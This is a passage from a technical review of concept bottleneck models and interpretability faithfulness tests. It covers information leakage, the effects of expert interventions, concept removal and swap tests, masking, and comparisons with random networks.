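Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage. The simplest is that training gives too little weight, λ, to concept errors. Increasing λ reduces leakage, but usually not to zero. When λ is above about 10, the model may fail to learn the classes, and leakage can rise again.

Leakage also increases when the concept scores can carry more information than the labels. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, so a model that can output any number can encode extra information in its score. Models with raw scores leaked more than models with probabilities, even at high λ.

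A third cause of leakage is an incomplete set of concepts. For example, a model might recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the information about spread too. When the researchers removed some of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

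The last cause is a head that is too simple. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. No weighted sum of the true values can separate the classes, but joint training can adjust the scores until one does:

| A | B | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | yes |
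| absent | present | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | yes |
| present | present | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a head that outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.3 is always right. When the true values replace the scores, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head is right only in the first case. In the experiments, giving a linear head a task it couldn't represent increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. This is a problem for concept explanations, because a linear head also makes it easy to divide a class score among concepts.

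### Penalising leakage in training

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add leakage to the quantity that training minimises. Their model, f-CBM, uses CLIP to process an image and its text together, and for each concept the penalty is

([I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))².

Because the difference is squared, training also penalises a score that carries less information about the class than its label does. The head replaces each fixed weight with a learned curve, so a concept's contribution can level off as its score rises. The contributions still add up to the class score.

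With the smaller of two versions of CLIP, the results on news articles with pictures and on 15 bird species were:

| Model | News accuracy (%) | News CTL | Bird accuracy (%) | Bird CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5 | – | 91.3 | – |
| Independent training | 97.3 | 0.027 | 66.2 | 0.032 |
| Label-free | 98.1 | 0.388 | 69.8 | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3 | 0.377 | 70.2 | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7 | 0.005 | 79.3 | 0.026 |

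CT-CBM, an earlier model, uses a smaller set of concepts and has a temporary bypass around them during training. On the news articles, f-CBM lost very little accuracy and nearly eliminated the measured leakage. Early in training, its score for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. By the end of training, the three scores were almost the same.

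f-CBM is trained to reduce CTL, so its CTL should be low, but it wasn't always the lowest. With the larger version of CLIP, f-CBM's CTL on birds was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for independent training.

The intervention test is better evidence. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers corrected more concepts. CT-CBM's accuracy fell, the label-free model's hardly changed, and the independently trained model's rose, levelled off, then fell slightly. But f-CBM started at 97.7%, so it could gain at most 2.3 points. The "true" values used for the corrections came from other models that measured how well each concept matched the picture and the text, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a person made the corrections.

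### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical. Concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model restricted to the list may be unable to recognise reptiles. The head then needs information about the class that the listed concepts don't provide.

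His main example uses the CUB bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained model identified the species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which had scores for the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed activations, reached 73.3%. Its concept predictions were about as good as the independent model's.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Let X be the image, C the true concepts, Ĉ the concept scores, and R the residual, which is the part of the model's representation that interventions leave alone. The conditions are

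sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

localisation: I(Y; Ĉ_i | R, other scores) ≈ I(Y; C_i | other concepts),

where the vertical bar means "when we already know". Sufficiency means that the residual supplies whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts. Localisation means that the information specific to a concept is in the score that an expert would correct, with no second copy in the residual.

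To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss, L_int, the class error when the head receives the true value of every concept along with the residual. Under idealised assumptions, minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. He has no such proof for localisation, but argues that it follows from a preference for simple solutions, because using the corrected value where it already is would be simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. In support, he trained an ordinary network with L_int but without the usual penalty for wrong concept predictions. To compute L_int, he set 22 of the network's neurons to the true concept values, as if they were concept scores. Correcting those neurons improved the network's predictions, and the neuron for a concept ranked an image with that concept above one without it 81% of the time.

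He divides the objections to leakage into three groups. The first is that leakage makes corrections unreliable. On the incomplete bird data, several leaky models already benefited from corrections, and L_int made others benefit too, including the hybrid model. After enough corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Corrections work best when they leave the leaked information intact. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, some models that stored leaked information in the concept scores still lost accuracy at first when corrected.

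The second objection is that leakage makes models uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability well enough to test this. He compared the concepts with the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and independent models, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. The average was 4.5 for two independent models trained from different starting points, but only 2.0 for the independent model and a hybrid trained without L_int.

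This comparison doesn't show how much the hybrid relies on its concepts. A contribution depends on the activation as well as the weight, and the unnamed activations, unlike the concept scores, don't have to stay between 0 and 1. Even with small weights, 500 unnamed activations can together contribute more than the five concepts with the largest contributions.

If a head receives only yes-or-no concept values, those values completely explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong, but they can't explain the true class. So he isn't quite right when he also argues that an incomplete list can't fully explain any model's predictions, leaky or not.

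He mostly accepts the third objection, which is about safety. Leakage may make corrections less reliable on unfamiliar data and may help a model learn shortcuts. He regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to answer that concern.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int measures what happens when an expert corrects every concept, but a doctor or birdwatcher will usually check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that correcting only some concepts can do arbitrarily large harm, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

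The proof uses one known concept C and one unlisted factor U, each 0 or 1, and a target of C + bU. The residual Z is 0 if the predicted concept Ĉ equals U, and 1 if they differ, so the head can recover U from Ĉ and Z. Suppose b is 10, C is 1 and U is 0, so the correct output is 1. If the model wrongly predicts that C is 0, then Z is 0 and the head outputs 0, an error of 1. If an expert then corrects Ĉ to 1 but leaves Z at 0, which still indicates that Ĉ equals U, the head computes U as 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10.

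If the concept prediction is wrong 1% of the time, correcting it raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The residual in this example is contrived, since it depends on the model's mistake. The example shows that corrections can do harm even when both conditions hold, but not that such harm is common.

To find out how common it is, the researchers trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was higher at some point along the way than before any correction. The researchers then added a second term, L_mono, which is the average of

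max(0, error after correcting one more concept − error before).

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without either term.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because the researchers counted any increase in error above 0.00000001. The largest increase averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone, which typically means the probability of the correct species falls from 0.800 to about 0.796. With L_mono, it was 0.0004. These are averages over all the test images, so a correction could still seriously harm the prediction for a particular bird.

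Another remedy is to update the residual when an expert corrects a concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a model that does this by learning how concepts and residual activations vary together. On CUB with 22 concepts, the model reached 68.2% accuracy before any corrections and over 90% after all the concepts were corrected. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9%. L_int was essential when the residual was large. With 500 residual activations and no L_int, correcting the concepts hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the model barely used them.

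### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that an incomplete set of concepts lowers accuracy, but they disagree about what to do when nobody can supply the missing ones. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suitable for a concept-based approach with those data. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage and a partial explanation.

They agree more on how a model should behave when an expert corrects it. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper on partial interventions with Christopher Banerji, who also worked with Parisini on the leakage measures. In it, they accept that leakage can be useful but call for evidence that corrections are safe at every step.

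The deeper disagreement is about what a concept score should mean. Parisini and colleagues want it to carry no more information than the concept itself, and they don't think good results under intervention, when concepts are corrected, are enough to show this. For example, a concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Both lists can contain information about the class that remains after the correction. Training with random corrections can teach the model to put more of this information in the list that a correct answer selects. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets, including CUB. In those models, a correction may improve the prediction partly because it selects the list with more information about the class.

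*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts controlled leakage of information about the class, but argues that information about one concept should never leak into another.

Where a model stores leaked information seems to matter more than whether it leaks. In the crow example, the leaked information is inside the score for "black wing", so anyone who takes 0.7 to mean "probably black" misreads the model. A hybrid model can keep this information in separate, unnamed activations, without changing the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues accept this in principle but warn that the model may then bypass the concepts and rely on the unnamed activations. This is easy to check with a linear head, because the contributions of the unnamed activations can be added up and shown beside those of the concepts. If "black wing" contributes 2 to the score for "crow"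 and the unnamed activations contribute 9, the user can see that the concept explains only a small part of the prediction.

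## Testing explanations by removing, inserting and swapping concepts

If "black wing" contributes 2 to the score for "crow", removing that concept should lower the score by about 2. Testing this doesn't require knowing how the network works. The usual method is to remove the concepts with the largest contributions, or keep only those, and compare the effect with that of removing or keeping the same number of random concepts.

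### Keeping and removing the top concepts

Let T_k be the k concepts that contribute most to the predicted class, and let p(S) be the model's accuracy when only the concepts in S remain. (Some researchers use the probability of the predicted class instead.) With n concepts in all, the four common measures are

sufficiency at k = p(T_k),

comprehensiveness at k = p(all) − p(all except T_k),

insertion = the average of p(T_k) for k = 1 to n,

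deletion = the average of p(all except T_k) for k = 1 to n.

A good explanation scores high on the first three and low on deletion. The earlier deletion scores for FACE and LAD, however, measure the drop in accuracy, so higher is better for them.

The Irish setter starts 2.5 points behind the spaniel and gains 3 points from its coat, 2 from its legs and 1 from its chest. We count a prediction of "setter" as 1 and anything else as 0. If we remove the concepts in order of contribution, the model still predicts "setter" without the coat, but not once the legs are also gone, so the deletion score is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33. If we add them in the same order, the coat alone is enough, so the insertion score is 1. The averages over all possible orders are 0.44 for deletion and 0.78 for insertion. Without this comparison, we would credit the explanation with excellent scores that mostly reflect what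 the model would do under any order.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, report both kinds of removal with random controls. Their model starts from CLIP's lists of numbers for a picture and for each class name, and turns both into concept scores, with negative scores set to 0. It multiplies the picture's score for each concept by the class's score for it, and the class score is the sum of the five largest products, apart from some rescaling. The accuracies were:

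| Images | Concepts (k) | Keep top k (%) | Keep random k (%) | Remove top k (%) | Remove random k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 47.44 | 18.34 | 59.91 | 74.51 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 70.73 | 36.15 | 31.62 | 62.48 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 79.16 | 54.91 | 12.87 | 47.80 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 81.72 | 76.42 | 3.86 | 22.08 |
| CUB | 1 | 40.36 | 19.21 | 43.16 | 58.79 |
| CUB | 2 | 62.28 | 38.91 | 20.90 | 41.19 |
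| CUB | 3 | 72.59 | 57.24 | 7.58 | 27.24 |
| CUB | 5 | 76.46 | 75.04 | 2.02 | 8.51 |

With nothing removed, accuracy was 81.74% on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB. Keeping the top five concepts therefore preserved all the accuracy on CUB and nearly all on ImageNet. The CUB result follows almost entirely from the design, though Shi and colleagues take it as a sign that these concepts capture most of the evidence. The predicted class's score never included more than five concepts, so keeping those five leaves it unchanged. Removing the others cannot raise any other class's score, because the products are never negative, so the prediction stays the same whatever the concepts are.

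The results for removing one to three concepts are more informative. Removing the top three lowered ImageNet accuracy to 12.87%, compared with 47.80% for three random concepts. The random concepts are a demanding control because Shi and colleagues drew them only from those with a positive contribution. A typical prediction has about ten of these, so five random ones will usually include two or three of the top five.

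Even this gap follows partly from the definition of the top three concepts as the ones whose loss lowers the predicted class's score most. But a lower score doesn't guarantee that another class will overtake the predicted one, since a concept such as "fur" may support a rival just as strongly. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that many of the top concepts favour the predicted class over its rivals.

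Shi and colleagues tested the concept names separately, and none of the figures above depends on them. They raised the model's scores for the concepts that an object detector had marked as present in each picture. Accuracy rose to 87.06% on ImageNet and 83.16% on CUB. When they shuffled which label went with which score, raising the scores by the same amount gave accuracies of only 81.08% and 53.54%.

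So the names carry some information, though perhaps less than the gap suggests. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts listed for the correct class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, raising those scores also revealed the correct class.

### Removal from the model or from a copy

Shi and colleagues removed concepts from the model they were explaining. Many explanations instead come from a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original. Removing a concept from the surrogate shows what the surrogate depends on, but the original may depend on different concepts.

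Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, built such a surrogate for CLIP. CLIP's own score for an image and a class name is v · t, where v is its list for the image and t its list for the name. The surrogate has a direction a_j for each concept, and its score is

f = Σ_j s_j, with s_j = (v · a_j)(t · a_j).

To test the explanations, Ozdemir and colleagues subtract the n largest terms from f and measure how far f falls. On 100 ImageNet classes, f fell by an average of 0.031 when they removed one concept, 0.082 for three, 0.126 for five and 0.226 for ten. They conclude that the concept directions are causally involved in reproducing CLIP's similarities.

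But subtracting terms from a sum always lowers it by exactly those terms. The four averages are the average sizes of the largest term, the three largest combined, and so on, so they have to increase as long as the terms are positive. The result would have looked the same if the directions had nothing to do with CLIP. The comparison with random concepts has the same weakness. Ten random terms out of 4,751 make up 0.2% of the score on average, so removing them was bound to have almost no effect.

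Changes in the prediction are less automatic, because they also depend on how close the other classes' scores are. Removing the top ten concepts changed the surrogate's prediction for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random ones, so ten terms out of thousands can decide some of the surrogate's predictions. This result is about the surrogate, which agreed with CLIP's top answer on 92.9% of images for the 100 classes but on only 72.4% for all of ImageNet.

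CLIP itself would be easy to test. If a_j has length 1, removing that direction from the image's list gives v − (v · a_j)a_j, and CLIP's score falls by exactly s_j. The surrogate's arithmetic therefore matches the effect on CLIP for a single concept, apart from any rescaling of the edited list. It does not match when several concepts are removed at once, because their directions overlap. Suppose two concepts have the same direction, with v · a = 0.5 and t · a = 0.4. Each has a term of 0.2, so removing both lowers the surrogate's score by 0.4, but CLIP's score by only 0.2, because the first removal leaves nothing along that direction. In the surrogate, the average cosine between two concept directions was 0.75, so the fall of 0.226 for ten concepts could greatly overstate the effect on CLIP.

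The concept names must also be tested separately here. Each direction started as CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "made of metal", but the surrogate classified almost nothing correctly with those starting directions. Training made it accurate by rotating them, and by the end the average cosine between a direction and its original phrase was 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees.

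FACE, LAD and the erasure methods described earlier stay closer to the original model because they run its own head on edited activations. But the test is fair only if rebuilding the activations doesn't by itself change the model's answer.

### Swapping concepts between two inputs

Instead of removing a concept, one can replace its value with the value from another image. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did this with a detector that classifies pictures of faces as real or fake. They used the paired encoding and decoding directions of Doumanoglou and colleagues to find sixteen concepts in one of its later layers. They then wrote an image's activations as

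x = x₀ + Σ_i u_i s_i,

where s_i is the encoding direction of concept i, u_i is its coefficient, and x₀ is a base point at which every concept is exactly on the threshold between present and absent.

The swap test combined the base point of one image (the source) with the coefficients of another (the target) and ran the rest of the detector on the result. The prediction matched the target's in 87.34% of cases.

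To judge the 87.34% score, we need to know how often the predictions would have matched anyway. About 78% of the test images were fake. If the pairs were random and the detector classified the same share as fake, source and target already had the same prediction in 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of pairs. An edit that did nothing would then have scored 66%, and one that made the detector classify every image as fake would have scored 78%. On these assumptions, the swap changed the prediction in at least 63% of the pairs that started out different. That is a substantial effect, but a weaker one than a reader might infer from the score alone. Vanian and colleagues don't report how they chose the pairs or what happened with random directions.

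A swap can succeed even if none of the sixteen directions is a meaningful concept. If the directions covered everything that varies in the layer, the swap would turn the source's activations into the target's, and the prediction would always match. Here, about 25 dimensions held over 90% of the variation, so swapping sixteen directions could transfer much of the information about the image.

As with the factorisations described earlier, a different set of directions could give exactly the same activations. The test therefore supports the claim that these sixteen directions contain much of what the detector uses, but it can't show that "fake mouth" is one of the detector's units. Swapping one coefficient at a time would be a better test, particularly if the predicted change in score matched the actual one.

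In a separate experiment, Vanian and colleagues added or removed concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, which corrected the answer for 99.8% of them. But the detector has only two classes, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. The researchers also knew which direction to move the score and chose concepts that strongly affected it. In a smaller experiment on 20 images, half of which the detector had classified correctly, similar edits moved the scores away from the original answer whether or not it was correct. The high correction rate therefore mainly shows that the edits have a strong effect on the detector's scores.

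One of the sixteen concepts was active in 0.0% of the images, real or fake, yet its sensitivity score for "real" was 0.98, among the highest. Pushing activations along a concept's direction can strongly affect the output even if the concept is not active in any image.

Vanian and colleagues also chose sixteen concepts partly because that number did well on these two tests, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The concept names are partly circular. "Fake mouth" gives the part of the face where the concept appears and the answer it supports, but not what is wrong with the mouth.

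### Masking parts of an image

Other tests change the image rather than the inside of the model. For a heat map, deletion removes the pixels with the highest values first and tracks the fall in class probability, while insertion adds them to a blank or blurred image. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also applies both tests to whole concepts, hiding or revealing the image region that belongs to each one. On a ResNet50, its method scored 51.2 on concept insertion and 8.7 on concept deletion, compared with 44.9 and 10.8 for ACE.

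Their method has an advantage in the pixel tests. It weights each concept by

(p − p′) / p,

where p is the class probability for the original image and p′ is the probability after setting the concept's region to zero. If hiding the beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak gets a weight of 0.25. These weights help to determine the final heat map, so the method has already used a masking test to decide what matters before another masking test evaluates it.

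A more basic problem is that a bird with a black hole in place of its beak resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may lose confidence because of the hole rather than the missing beak. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when we blacken the beak, and to 0.6 when we blacken an equal area of background, only 0.1 of the fall is specific to the beak. This test therefore needs an equal-area comparison, just as tests inside the network need random concepts. Even then, the outline of the hole can show the shape of the beak.

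Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, used masking to test concept scores instead of class scores. They divided 40 photographs of retinas into about seven pieces each and made 50 versions of every photograph with different pieces blacked out. Two systems rated the presence of lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). One was MedSAM, which outlines regions of medical images, and the other was a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt. For each concept, Mollapour and colleagues calculated the correlation between how strongly a mask affected the concept's evidence and how far the concept score changed, in either direction. Across four collections of photographs, the correlations were:

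| System | Lesions | Blood vessels | Optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Vision-language model | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

The vision-language model's scores for blood vessels correlated most strongly with the masks, and only these correlations were statistically significant in all four collections. But vessels run through most of the retina, and each piece covers about a seventh of the photograph, so a score that changed whenever a large part of the image went black would produce much the same correlation. Because the calculation ignores the direction of the change, a model whose vessel score rose as vessels were removed could also show a strong correlation.

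A high correlation didn't guarantee that the system relied on the right part of the image. MedSAM's highest correlation for lesions, 0.62, came from a collection where the regions that mattered most to its lesion score were mostly not lesions. Their match with the real lesions scored 0.22 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Mollapour and colleagues also fitted a surrogate that predicted how the concept scores would respond to each mask. It accounted for 72% of the variation on these same lesions, so the response was predictable even though it largely depended on the wrong parts of the image.

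They also inserted an irrelevant date or hospital logo and measured the overlap between the explanations before and after (the number of elements in both divided by the number in either). In the same collection, a logo left MedSAM's explanation for the optic disc almost unchanged (overlap 0.98) but reduced the overlap for blood vessels to 0.25. The test works without black holes in the image or knowledge of the right explanation, provided that the inserted item plainly shouldn't matter.

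Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that masking can create unrealistic images and that their correlations don't prove causation. The experiment has no class score, so it can't show whether any classifier uses these concepts.

### Tests with a known answer

Artificial images let researchers remove a part without leaving a hole. The FunnyBirds benchmark, which Elisha and colleagues also used, consists of artificial birds with separate beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Removing one part at a time shows how much the classifier depends on it, and an explanation can be judged against these results. Three scores measure whether the explanation covers all the important parts, covers only those parts, and distinguishes between classes. ConEx scored 0.78, 0.64 and 0.92, and the best results among the other methods were 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88. Its lead is small. Elisha and colleagues also supplied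 the five parts as concepts, so the test doesn't show whether ConEx would have discovered them.

Researchers can also plant a concept in ordinary images, as in the earlier experiments with captions on photographs and timestamps on pictures of skin lesions. They know exactly which images contain it, and they can compare each image with an otherwise identical one. The actual effect is

effect = score with the concept − score without it,

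and the error of an explanation is the difference between this effect and the contribution that the explanation gives.

Researchers who plant a concept know that it is in the data, but not whether the network has learned to use it. A network may not use a timestamp that perfectly predicts the class because another feature is easier to learn, and an explanation that omits the timestamp is then correct. Planted concepts also tend to be simple and fixed in form, so a method that finds a timestamp may still fail to separate a long snout from the rest of a fox's head.

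For text, people can make the edits by hand. CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, includes reviews that people rewrote to change what they say about one aspect, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Suppose a model predicts 4.2 stars for a review that praises the food and 2.9 for a version that criticises it, so the effect of the change is −1.3 stars. An explanation that estimates this effect as −0.4 has an error of 0.9.

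Such pairs test both whether a concept is labelled correctly and how the model uses it. The people who edit the review decide what "food" means without looking at the model's activations. If a direction labelled "food" really represents general enthusiasm, moving along it will give the wrong estimate of the effect of edits that change only what the review says about food. However, people rarely change just one thing. A complaint may be longer or more strongly worded than the praise it replaces, and the measured effect includes the model's response to those differences. Averaging over many writers reduces the effect of accidental differences, but not of differences that complaints usually share.

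### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a brain-imaging study, the source of its title, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict social emotions.

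*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a large-scale test of one of these methods, sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of trained language models of many sizes and of models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders reconstructed the activations about equally well and got similar scores on an automatic measure of how interpretable their features were.

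Random networks can produce such results because they still pass on information about the input. Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear classifier can read colour and shape from an untrained network. So if a method finds "red" in a trained network, that alone is not evidence that training produced it.

The same comparison is possible for every test in this section. One runs the complete method, including the search for concepts, on several networks with random weights. If r of N random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

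p = (r + 1) / (N + 1)

is the probability of doing so well if the trained network were no different from the random ones. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05.

An explanation of a random network can still score highly on a removal test. A random network also computes class scores from its activations, and some directions affect those scores more than others. Removing the most influential directions will change its answers more than removing random ones, so an explanation that lists those directions is faithful. The high score is therefore consistent with a working test, but it shows that a high score isn't evidence that a network has learned a concept, let alone that the concept is named correctly.

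*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that adding the missing statistical correction wouldn't be enough, because more than one explanation can fit what a network computes. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical and causal claim and testing it against alternatives. The relevant alternatives depend on the claim. The table shows which claim a good result on each test supports: that the concept has the right name, that the class score depends on it, or that the listed concepts are enough to account for the output.

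| Test | Naming | Use | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top concepts | No | Partly | Yes, if the result isn't built into the model |
| Remove the top concepts from the original model | No | Yes, if random concepts do less | No |
| Subtract terms from a surrogate's score | No | Only for the surrogate | No |
| Swap all the coefficients | No | For the whole set, not single concepts | Partly, since the base point stays |
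| Edit concepts until the answer changes | No | Weakly | No |
| Shuffle the concept labels | Yes, if the labels don't reveal the class | Partly | No |
| Mask a region and watch the concept score | Weakly | No | No |
| Mask a region and watch the class score | No | For the region, if equal areas elsewhere do less | No |
| Plant a concept, or edit only that concept | Yes | Yes | Only if the test covers every concept |
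| Compare with random networks | Rules out names that fit any network | Shows whether the dependence is learned | Shows whether any network would do as well |
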